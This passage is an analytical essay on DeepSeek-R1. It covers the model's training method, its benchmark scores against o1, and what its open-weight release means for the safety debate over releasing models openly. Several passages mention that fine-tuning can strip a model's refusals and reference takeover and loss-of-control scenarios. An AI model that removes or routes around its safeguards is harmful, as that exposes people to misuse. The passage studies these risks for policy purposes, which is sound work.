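# DeepSeek-R1 as evidence in the AI safety dispute over open-weight models

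## The release of DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute it entered

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It works through a problem in writing before it answers, an approach the American company OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier with its model o1. R1 scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download, keep and modify R1, while OpenAI kept o1 on its own computers and charged for access.

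By then, people worried about severe risks from AI had been arguing for more than a year over whether developers should release strong models openly. Some took R1 as proof that open release spreads dangerous capabilities and speeds up their growth. Others took it as proof that American companies gain little safety by keeping their models closed, since a Chinese company could publish something nearly as good. These readings rest on several predictions, and R1 is much better evidence on some than on others.

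### Weights, open models and reasoning models

A language model consists of a program and a large set of numbers, called weights, which the program combines with a user's text to produce a reply. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them has the model. R1 has 671 billion weights.

A closed model stays under its developer's control, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a paid interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can retrain the model for purposes its developer never intended, and the developer can no longer monitor what they do with it or take it back. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital, for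 example, need not send patient records to an outside company.

Many writers call such models "open-source", a slightly imprecise term. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training, but not its training data. For that reason, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) declined to call it truly open source in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*.

Developers build a model like R1 in two phases. First they train it to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. This produces a base model, which writes fluently and can reproduce many facts but follows instructions poorly. Later training shapes how the model behaves and adds special skills. For a reasoning model, this later training is largely reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and so makes similar attempts more likely. The model learns to write out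 a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same ability. A developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger model.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with a technical paper, an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, and six smaller models distilled from R1. The smaller models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. DeepSeek made them by retraining existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

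DeepSeek released the code and models under the permissive MIT licence and expressly invited people to build commercial products on R1 and to distil it. For people who did not want to run such a large model themselves, it sold access at $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI charged $60 for the same quantity from o1, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025). Mowshowitz liked the lower price, but he liked even more that R1 shows its chain of thought to the user, which o1 did not. This also matters for distillation, because a developer can copy only the reasoning it can see.

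### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the base version of V3, a model it had released in December 2024. It had trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the further training that turned V3-Base into R1. An expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, puts the cost of that further training at $294,000 in rented chip time.

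DeepSeek trained R1-Zero first, skipping the usual step of training a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program scored each final answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The model also earned a reward for laying out its working in the required format, but DeepSeek did not grade the working itself.

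The training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares the 16 attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *std* the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 (ignoring the format reward), so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, contributes nothing to the adjustment because all the attempts get the same reward.

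During 10,400 of these steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0%, the figure Mercer and colleagues repeat.) The answers grew longer, and words associated with rechecking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base already had the potential for this because it had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and that bringing it out took hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

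R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and general questions. R1 is the repaired version, which DeepSeek built in four stages:

1. *Cold start.* DeepSeek gathered correct solutions from R1-Zero, used human annotators and V3 to turn them into readable, conversational prose, and trained V3-Base on several thousand of the results. The model now followed instructions far better, but it scored only 59.0% on the AIME.
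2. *First reinforcement learning.* This repeated the R1-Zero recipe with an extra reward for sticking to one language. The AIME score recovered to 74.0%.
3. *Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples.* DeepSeek sampled many solutions from the stage-two model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and the like, and trained V3-Base on the whole set. AIME: 78.1%.
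4. *Second reinforcement learning.* Besides the checkable problems, DeepSeek used reward models, which are models that rate an answer's helpfulness or harmlessness. It confined them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use R1's ratings kept climbing while its programming got worse. The final AIME score was 79.8%.

The four stages of work raised R1's AIME score about two points above R1-Zero's. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on some tests, scoring 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions where R1-Zero scored 75.8%. But DeepSeek gained a model whose output people could read and that they would want to use. The distilled models took even less work, since DeepSeek trained the Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning on them.

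### How close R1 came to o1

Guo and colleagues compare R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. A selection of the scores:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | contest mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
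| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 scored almost the same in mathematics and contest programming. o1 did better on science questions and much better on factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so a gap of a point or less means very little.

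Mowshowitz, who had gathered users' reports as well as test scores, put R1 "a notch below o1" and further behind o1 Pro, a more expensive version that OpenAI already sold. He also expected OpenAI to release a stronger model, o3, probably within a month or two. R1 was therefore close behind the frontier, the most capable models of the time.

### The dispute at the end of 2024

By then the safety community, loosely the people who work on or worry about catastrophic risks from AI, had split over the open release of frontier models like this one. One group, here called the restriction side, opposed such releases. The tolerance side would accept some or all of them, or saw no point in working against them.

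Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They grant that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the worst dangers, such as real help with biological weapons or with attacks on infrastructure. Their case is about models they expected soon, some of which they argue developers should not release openly, "at least not initially".

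The argument against releasing weights is that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it. They can also train in dangerous skills that the developer never tested for. A good result on a safety test before release therefore doesn't guarantee how the model will behave afterwards. If harm does appear, the developer can't recall the model or make anyone install a corrected version, and the people with the worst intentions have the most reason to keep the old one.

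Supporters of openness often point to ordinary software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix its faults. Seger and colleagues doubt that this applies to AI models. Faults in a model take long and costly research to understand, and the fixes are rarely simple, so they expect publication to help attackers more than defenders. They propose instead staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and public oversight of the companies.

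DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo and colleagues, concede that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its protections. When they asked R1 1,120 questions on risky subjects, it gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them without a filter and 8.5% with the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. A downloaded copy does not include that filter, so whoever runs it would have to build their own.

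The restriction side also argued that releasing American models openly helps rival countries. NTIA observed in July 2024 that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. A developer in a "country of concern", an official term that covers China, could take one, save the cost of training its own, learn from the design, and avoid some of the effect of American limits on chip exports. NTIA added that nobody knew how much this would help. R1 mostly reverses the situation, since it is a Chinese model that Americans could download, although two of its six distilled models were built on Meta's weights.

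The tolerance side's central idea was marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who included academics and people at Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, set it out most carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that a developer can neither recall released weights nor monitor their use, but they object to how studies compare the risk of open models with the risk that already exists. They say an analyst should name the threat and the likely attacker, work out how much risk and defence already exist, show what open models add, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks.

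This defence of open models was partial. A model that recites facts about pathogens adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable and hard to defend against for fake sexual images of real people.

The method assesses known threats using evidence from existing models, so it is weakest on the dangers that most worry advocates of restriction. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and they don't address AI takeover scenarios. Seger and colleagues were arguing about future models, for which that kind of evidence could not yet exist. NTIA recognized that proof of the need to restrict a model might arrive only after someone had released it.

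There were other reasons to tolerate open weights. Outside researchers need weights for much of the work on how models function and fail, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company retires it. The developer of a closed model also decides alone what the model may do for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues thought open weights would let more people make that decision and reduce the power of a few companies, though not that of the chip makers. Seger and colleagues accept these benefits but think their proposed alternatives to open release could provide much of the same benefit.

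Another argument against restricting open weights was that it would be futile. NTIA pointed out that a country that banned them alone would have to block websites to stop its citizens from downloading models published elsewhere. Without American open models to build on, other countries might also turn to those of America's rivals. This argument is stronger when foreign models are better, so the release of a Chinese model near the level of o1 strengthened it.

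NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open-weight models or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the models and, among other things, to measure the lag between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open one matching it.

Six months later there was R1, and people on both sides held it up as confirming or refuting one or more of six expectations:

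1. Keeping Western weights closed would keep a model like R1 from appearing in China.
2. Releasing a strong reasoning model would spread its ability to developers who did not have it.
3. Open-weight models would catch up with closed ones, and the lag would shrink towards nothing.
4. A strong open release would make the leading labs move faster and sharpen the race between the United States and China.
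5. Someone would use a freely available reasoning model to do serious harm.
6. Releases of this kind would go on at ever higher levels of ability, with neither companies nor governments setting a limit.

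## How each side read the release

People began interpreting R1 within days of its release, many of them from outside the AI safety community. Those from within it included Zvi Mowshowitz; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued from outside the community, as did several people who make their living from open software. Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, shares the community's expectation that AI will change society much sooner than most people think, but he opposes many of the rules its members have proposed.

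### Mowshowitz and Bengio on the danger

Mowshowitz gave the restriction side's fullest early response. He began with its usual point, that a release is permanent and anyone can remove the safeguards. "None of our known alignment techniques survive contact with open weights," Mowshowitz wrote. (Alignment techniques are the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend.)

Mowshowitz extended his argument after DeepSeek turned a base model into R1, a reasoning model, for very little money. He passed on an estimate of $2 million to $3 million in computing, and DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 strengthens his case. If reasoning is that cheap to add, a company that publishes a good base model has more or less published a reasoning version without safeguards, because someone will soon make it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued along similar lines. However, Mowshowitz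 noted that DeepSeek's January paper had almost nothing on the problems and checking programs DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, so the low price applies only to developers that can supply their own.

Mowshowitz then asked what people would do with such models. Some would tell them to make money without regard to the consequences, some would want help with terrorism or cyberattacks, and some would tell a model to improve itself or take over the world, perhaps as a joke. He dismissed the reply that nobody would be so stupid. He thought the only known protection was that the models of the day, including R1, were too weak to do the worst things. People also proposed that well-meaning users would be protected by having better models than malicious users. That works only if well-meaning users keep their lead and are willing to use it, and if defence isn't much harder than attack.

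Mowshowitz also answered the argument that openness spreads power. He argued that taking control away from any one group empowers people as long as they are the most capable actors, but empowers AIs once AIs are more capable. Everyone then comes under pressure to hand decisions to AIs or lose out to those who do, and nobody can stop the process. This could happen without any malice.

Nearly all of this concerns models much stronger than R1. He was fairly calm about R1 itself. He thought it raised the risk of some catastrophe or expensive mess, but that the world would probably cope, partly because OpenAI was about to release o3-mini and o3. Those models would give attackers another route to the same ability and defenders a better tool.

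His recommendations hardly changed. He wrote that the basic facts were already "priced in", a finance term for news that doesn't move prices because traders expected it. In his view, R1 made matters more urgent but didn't change their direction. He still wanted the government to learn more about large training runs, the labs to improve their security, and the United States to talk to China. He also wanted much more work on alignment, including ways to make it compatible with open models.

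Mowshowitz told his readers to be sceptical of this conclusion, as they should be whenever people respond to bad news by calling for the same plan "now more than ever", especially if the news makes the plan less likely to work. He defended it on the grounds that he knew of nothing better that was politically possible, and he invited suggestions.

Bengio was more divided. At a panel in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued that open-source development was the most effective way to keep AI from doing harm, because more people could find and fix its problems. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Bengio replied that openness also made the technology available to criminals, but conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

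In VinFuture Prize's interview *'AI godfather' sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he said that terrorists might use fully distributed models like DeepSeek's for disinformation, cyberattacks or even biological weapons. He also said that R1 had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

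Yet Bengio's own research group uses open-weight models. In a talk later in 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that they speed up research, including safety research, and help to share power, but that nobody can keep bad actors from using them. He said a person who wanted humanity gone could instruct a powerful enough model to pursue that goal, though models that powerful were not yet out. So his fear, like Mowshowitz's, was mainly about models that would come after R1.

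Mowshowitz and Bengio differ somewhat on whether anyone can make open weights safe. Mowshowitz wrote in a heading that nothing could fix the problem, but in the text below it he referred only to known techniques. Bengio later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which lists 16 technical challenges in training, testing and monitoring such models. These are things nobody can yet do well, so the list supports Mowshowitz's claim about known techniques but not his claim that nothing could fix the problem.

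### The shrinking American lead

Other members of the safety community were more interested in who had made R1 than in its release. Hendrycks wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that "any AI strategy that depends on a lasting U.S. lead is fragile." He thought China had roughly caught up. *AISN 47 Reasoning Models*, an issue of his centre's newsletter, reported that R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that the centre had helped to create. No publicly available system had done better at the time.

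The gap between American and Chinese companies matters to safety because some plans for avoiding catastrophe depend on a lead. In one version, an American company gets well ahead of everyone else, then uses the extra time to work out how to make its next models safe before building them. If a Chinese company is only a few months behind, the American company has at most a few months for that work.

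Mowshowitz replied that "roughly caught up" went too far, because R1 was not quite at the level of o1, let alone o3. But he accepted Hendrycks's conclusion that a strategy relying on the lead is fragile, which he said was true by definition, since any strategy is fragile if it relies on something that might not last. He is right, so Hendrycks did not need R1 to establish the point, though R1 could change how soon one should expect the lead to fail.

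Some people in AI governance went further on the community's online forums. They had thought the American lead was about two years, and now put it at three to twelve months. They also doubted that American companies could stop China from stealing their weights. If both were true, an American plan to win the race and then impose limits on everyone else did not look very promising, and an international agreement mattered more than they had thought. They could not tell whether R1 made such an agreement more likely. Their views had changed partly because of R1 and partly because of shorter forecasts for human-level AI, the new Trump administration, the size of planned data centres, and OpenAI's discovery that models improve when they have more time to reason.

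Mowshowitz quoted two outsiders on the significance of DeepSeek's small size. The economist John Horton thought that anyone hoping to steer AI by policy had to reckon with the fact that a company of perhaps 100 employees had released a model this good under a permissive licence. The software writer Patrick McKenzie inferred that it was unlikely that only about five labs matter, since ten thousand companies could find 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars. Mowshowitz answered that they would need the right engineers, since Meta had spent far more and achieved far less. He reckoned that at least 9,900 of the ten thousand should not try.

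### The defenders of open weights

Ball (2025) made the most careful case for openness in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*. He granted that malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards, but he thought neither o1 nor R1 was capable of anything truly dangerous, such as carrying out a large cyberattack by itself. He argued that until models can do such things, the benefits of open weights exceed the risks.

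Ball said the benefits of open-weight models included safety research by outsiders, use in regulated industries and government offices where data rules can prohibit closed models, and the influence a country gains when the rest of the world builds on its models. He thought R1 exposed a weakness in American policy on open-weight models. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models openly, and politicians in Washington derided it for this about as often as they applauded it. The year before, Congress had come close to passing the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban such releases. Ball also criticised prominent proposals from the safety community that would have had much the same effect.

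He also argued that nobody should expect to keep a method like o1's secret, because it was an algorithm, some lines of code that a good team could work out. He wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". He still saw a purpose in American limits on chip exports, because a country needs a great many chips to serve a model to millions of people, whoever discovered the method.

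LeCun said much less about risk. In a post of 24 January 2025, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he told people who thought China was overtaking the United States that they were misreading the news. "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones," he wrote. He argued that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open tools such as Meta's Llama models, and that everyone could now benefit from DeepSeek's work. The trade press reported his argument, including ITPro's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has Silicon Valley flustered*.

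Taken literally, LeCun's claim was wrong, because R1 had at best matched o1 and OpenAI already had stronger models. His point about Llama also helps the other side. If Meta's open models helped a Chinese company nearly match the best American models, that supports the warning that open release helps rivals. LeCun thought this was good news, but an opponent could accept the facts in his post and still object to open release.

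Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, went further in *DeepSeek Proves It* (2025), presenting R1 as proof that open source is the secret to dominating technology markets. This claim is about business and could be true whether or not open release is safe. Mowshowitz complained that many people celebrating R1 had not stopped to think for five seconds about the consequences. That is a fair criticism of LeCun's post but not of Ball.

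### Two arguments that can both be right

None of these writers set out a full argument in numbered steps, but one can put two together from what they wrote. The first is about harm:

1. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can have them, permanently.
2. Anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and cheaply add abilities such as reasoning.
3. Developers like DeepSeek will go on releasing models as the models become more capable.
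4. Above some level of ability, a model that everyone has and nobody controls will lead to catastrophe.
5. So if releases like R1 continue, they will lead to catastrophe, and the world would be safer without them.

R1 supports the second step, because DeepSeek showed how cheap it was to add reasoning. It gives some support to the third, since DeepSeek says it wants to develop and release AI as capable as people. It has almost no bearing on the fourth, the step the argument depends on most. Ball and Mowshowitz agree that R1 was below the dangerous level, wherever that is.

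The second argument is about futility:

1. DeepSeek built and released a model close to o1, although OpenAI had kept o1's weights and methods to itself.
2. DeepSeek, or someone like it, would have done so whatever Western developers did with their own weights.
3. Others will match later Western models just as quickly and release the results.
4. So dangerous abilities will become freely available at about the same time whether or not Western developers withhold their weights.
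5. Withholding weights has real costs, for research among other things.
6. So Western developers and governments should not withhold them.

R1 fully establishes the first step of this argument. R1 alone can't establish the second, which is a claim about something that did not happen. The third overgeneralizes from one case.

People often treat these as opposing arguments, but the first is about what happens when anyone releases a dangerous model, and the second is about what one group achieves by holding back. Suppose that free access to a model of some future level would do an amount of harm *H*, and that someone else will release an equally capable model with probability *q* whatever you do. By keeping your own model closed, you prevent on average

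$$(1 - q) \times H$$

The first argument is that *H* is enormous and the second is that *q* is close to 1, and both can be true. If a country stops its own boats from overfishing but its neighbours carry on, it may save very few fish, even though overfishing is just as harmful as before. Mowshowitz seems to hold roughly this combination of views. He thinks continued releases could get everyone killed and that any strategy that needs closed models to stay ahead is fragile.

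The formula leaves out two points that favour restriction. If *H* is the end of civilisation and *q* is 0.95, the remaining 5% still justifies a great deal of effort. The formula also ignores delay. If someone else releases a dangerous model a year later, people have an extra year to repair software or prepare for an epidemic.

The futility argument is also available to every developer. DeepSeek could reason that if it did not release R1, Alibaba would soon release something similar, and Alibaba could say the same of DeepSeek. Each would be right that its own release added little, but together they would cause all of the harm. So even if the argument is sound, it only counts against one developer holding back alone. It does not count against an agreement that binds all of them, and it may be a reason to want one.

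### Where they do conflict

The main disagreement is over what to do, starting with when to restrict open releases. Ball would accept them until models are shown to have dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz thinks that is too late, since people may discover the abilities only after a release that nobody can reverse. Ball's policy therefore depends on someone testing each model well enough beforehand, and Seger and colleagues had already explained why a good result before release does not establish what the model can do once modified. However, restricting models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous is sure to have drawbacks, and a government that acts on forecasts of danger may impose those drawbacks for years without need.

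They also disagree about how to respond to China. If *q* is high because of Chinese developers, one can try to lower it through an agreement, as Mowshowitz wanted, or accept it and compete, which is closer to Ball's position. Mowshowitz admitted that talks with China had never looked very promising, but he feared that if open releases continued unchecked, governments would run out of reasonable ways to intervene and resort to unreasonable ones. Ball was more worried about the damage from premature regulation, and much of his writing on R1 was about American states passing bad AI laws.

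Some positions fall in between. *Beyond the binary* (2026), from the European think tank CFG, recommends "selective openness", with measures meant to keep safe openness possible once models are more capable and harder to govern. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone still has to decide which models to withhold and what to do when a developer in another country releases a similar one.

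### How far R1 should have moved anyone

Like Mowshowitz, Ball (2025) called R1 "priced in", writing in *Novus Ordo Seclorum* ten days after the release. He said R1 had not especially shocked him because he had predicted in September 2024 that a Chinese lab would replicate o1 within a few months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with the trend. People who favored quite different policies thus all said that events had gone roughly as they expected.

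They could all be telling the truth. How far an event should move someone between two views depends on how probable it was on each of them. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{event on view A})}{P(\text{event on view B})}$$

In an invented example, someone starts with even odds between view A, that open release of frontier models will end in catastrophe, and view B, that it does more good than harm. Suppose A's supporters would have given an 80% chance to a Chinese company releasing a near-frontier model by early 2025, because they expect developers to be reckless. Suppose B's supporters would have given it 70%, because they think good ideas can't be contained. The ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, so the release shifts the odds only slightly, from 50–50 to about 53–47.

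If the release had not happened, the same calculation would use probabilities of 20% and 30%, and the odds would move to 40 to 60. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Chance of the release on A | Chance on B | Odds of A to B if it happens | Odds of A to B if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53 to 47 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 20% | 80 to 20 | 20 to 80 |
| 95% | 95% | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |

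In the first two rows, A's supporters were equally confident that the release would come, so they could honestly say "priced in" in both. But in the second row the release is strong evidence for their view, because B's supporters thought it unlikely. Whether R1 counts for one side therefore depends on what the *other* side expected, and the phrase "priced in" has no bearing on that. Both Ball and Mowshowitz say they saw R1 coming, at least in outline, so their dispute looks more like the first row or the third.

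Mowshowitz had already accounted for the danger of open weights, but not for how closely other developers were following the leaders. He wrote that DeepSeek's models had made him greatly reduce his estimates of the American lead and of closed models' lead over open ones. He thought most of that change should have come with V3 in December, before R1.

The right-hand column can be used to test claims that a plan is needed "now more than ever". If R1 strengthens the case for a plan, then the case should have weakened if nothing like R1 had appeared. In the first row, it would have weakened by more than the release strengthened it, because the absence of an expected release is the bigger surprise. Campaigners who would have argued just as strongly for the same plan if no such model had appeared in January did not base the plan on R1. The test applies equally to those who already wanted fewer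 restrictions and saw R1 as a reason for them.

A person can pass this test and keep their plan, because they may come to think the danger greater or nearer while the best available response stays the same. That was Mowshowitz's defence. Most of his proposals were cheap ways to gather information or prepare, which he thought worth doing across a wide range of forecasts. His position is reasonable, but it also means that he couldn't have learned much about whether the plan was a good one from either R1 or its absence.

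### What a fair test would need

R1 can confirm or refute an expectation only if someone stated it beforehand, and clearly enough that it could turn out wrong. Ball's September 2024 prediction qualifies because it named an event and a rough date. In 2023, Seger and colleagues warned about highly capable future models, so a model that does no great harm in 2025 can't refute their warnings. Loose wording also causes confusion after the event. Hendrycks and Mowshowitz were looking at much the same model, but one thought China had roughly caught up and the other did not.

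An outcome is also evidence for a view only if the rival view made it less likely. Ball was right about replication, but someone who wants to restrict open weights could have made the same prediction, so his success is little evidence for his views on restriction. R1 is much better evidence of how far ahead the Americans were. Ball wrote that when OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, many observers assumed its methods were years ahead of any foreign competitor's. R1 nearly matched o1 four months later, which is very hard to reconcile with that assumption. If, to use invented numbers, people who believed in a lead of years would have given this a 5% chance, and people who believed in a lead of months 60%, then even odds between the two views would move to about 92 to 8 in favor of a lead of months.

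Several of the six expectations are claims about causes, which also need an account of what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the labs were going to speed up anyway, the fact that they sped up after R1 doesn't show that R1 caused it.

Two defenders of openness differed on whether American publishing had helped China. In *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025), William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, said that American AI would probably be further along if OpenAI had kept publishing its research. "And China would be just as far ahead," he added, which suggests that American publishing made little difference to China. LeCun thought DeepSeek had gained from what Meta published, in which case closing those models might have slowed it down. Nobody can test what would have happened in 2024 without Llama, but researchers can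 examine which Western weights, papers and model outputs DeepSeek used, and how close other Chinese developers were to the same result.

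## Could keeping Western weights closed have prevented R1?

DeepSeek nearly matched o1 even though OpenAI kept o1's weights closed. People who think withholding weights is futile often cite only this result. But DeepSeek needed a training method, chips, money and perhaps the outputs of other companies' models as well as a base model, and a different kind of control applies to each.

The main advocates of closed weights had not promised that this policy would prevent a model like R1. Seger and colleagues were worried about misuse, and NTIA said only that open American weights could save a rival some training costs. The expectation that it would prevent such a model was more of a background assumption, like the one Ball described, that OpenAI's methods were years ahead of those used abroad.

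| Ingredient | Where DeepSeek got it | Control that bears on it | State of that control in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trained its own | Closed and well-guarded weights | In place at OpenAI and Anthropic, not at Meta |
| Method | Published research, its own work, the example of o1 | Secrecy | OpenAI hid o1's method but sold o1 |
| Chips | Nvidia, mostly H800s | US export controls | In force since 2022, with a gap until late 2023 |
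| Money | A Chinese hedge fund | None in Western hands | None |
| Other models' outputs | Disputed | Limits on who may use a model, and for what | Terms of service and regional blocks |

### The base model was DeepSeek's own

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, which it trained from scratch. There is no public evidence that the company had the weights of o1 or any other closed Western model.

This rests partly on DeepSeek's word, but anyone can download V3 and examine its structure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek had already tested the main parts of the design in its previous model, V2. Weights trained for one structure are of little use in another, so V3 can't be a lightly altered copy of Meta's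 large Llama models, which use all their weights for every token. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare V3's structure with o1's.

So closed weights did what closed weights can do. OpenAI's apparently stayed at OpenAI, and DeepSeek didn't need them.

Meta's open weights make the answer less certain. DeepSeek used Llama for two of the small distilled models but not for R1 itself. LeCun and Mowshowitz both thought DeepSeek had benefited from Llama, and Mowshowitz wrote that Meta had let China catch up faster by releasing its weights, but neither said by how much. If they are right, DeepSeek gained mainly know-how and tools from Llama, which probably helped it more in its first year than when it designed V3. R1 was developed while OpenAI kept its weights closed and Meta published its own, and nobody has tried a policy under which every Western company keeps its weights closed.

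R1 also provides no evidence about whether closed weights could be stolen. A commenter on the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that, unless something changed, China and several others could more or less immediately steal the first models to outperform almost all people. The commenter allowed that a thief might lack the chips to run such a model on a large scale. But if a company withholds its weights and then fails to protect them, it hasn't kept them closed in the sense that matters here.

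### The method was mostly public

Much of R1's training method came from papers that American companies had published. Researchers at Google had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out their reasoning. OpenAI had published the standard way of training a language model by reinforcement learning, including an algorithm from 2017 called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well each attempt is going. Group relative policy optimisation, the method DeepSeek used for R1, takes less computation because it doesn't use a second model.

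*DeepSeek-R1* compares GRPO with PPO, an old algorithm published by OpenAI, on mathematics problems using a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned it. So DeepSeek could probably have built a reasoning model with PPO, though it would have cost more.

OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained o1. But in September 2024 it had shown that long chains of thought worked, and roughly on which kinds of problem, which made spending heavily on them less of a gamble for other companies. DeepSeek tried its recipe on a model of 30 billion weights, got promising results, and only then scaled it up to V3-Base. It's unclear how much of this DeepSeek would have tried without o1.

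Besides his prediction in print, Ball made bets that a Chinese lab would replicate o1 within three months of its release. R1 came out four months after OpenAI first showed o1, but DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before releasing R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes using a model of the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen team had also released a preview of a reasoning model by that month.

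Mowshowitz, who had been present online when Ball made the wager, gave him full credit for it but disagreed about what it proved. He agreed that other companies were bound to produce some reasoning model in time. But he did not think the evidence in September justified expecting one this good this quickly, let alone made that outcome obvious. He also thought Ball went too far in saying that an algorithm gives its discoverer no lasting protection.

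I lean towards Mowshowitz on the general point, since one good bet is not much evidence about how quickly rivals will copy later methods. But Ball was right about this case, and right that closing weights has no effect on it. OpenAI could have delayed imitators only by hiding o1 altogether, which would have meant giving up the income from o1 and leaving outside researchers and governments unaware that such models existed.

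In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written the week after R1's release, Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending very little on it, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore compete for a while, though he expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, R1 also came at about the easiest time there would ever be to match a leading reasoning model. Amodei's company sells such models, so he had an interest in making this argument, but the low cost of R1's own training supports his claim that a company could compete at that stage without spending much.

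### The chips were mostly legal when DeepSeek bought them

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months, a figure it repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Training R1-Zero and R1 took about twelve days in total on 512 H800s.

Outsiders can check whether these numbers fit together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight in use and each token of text, so V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens imply

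$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

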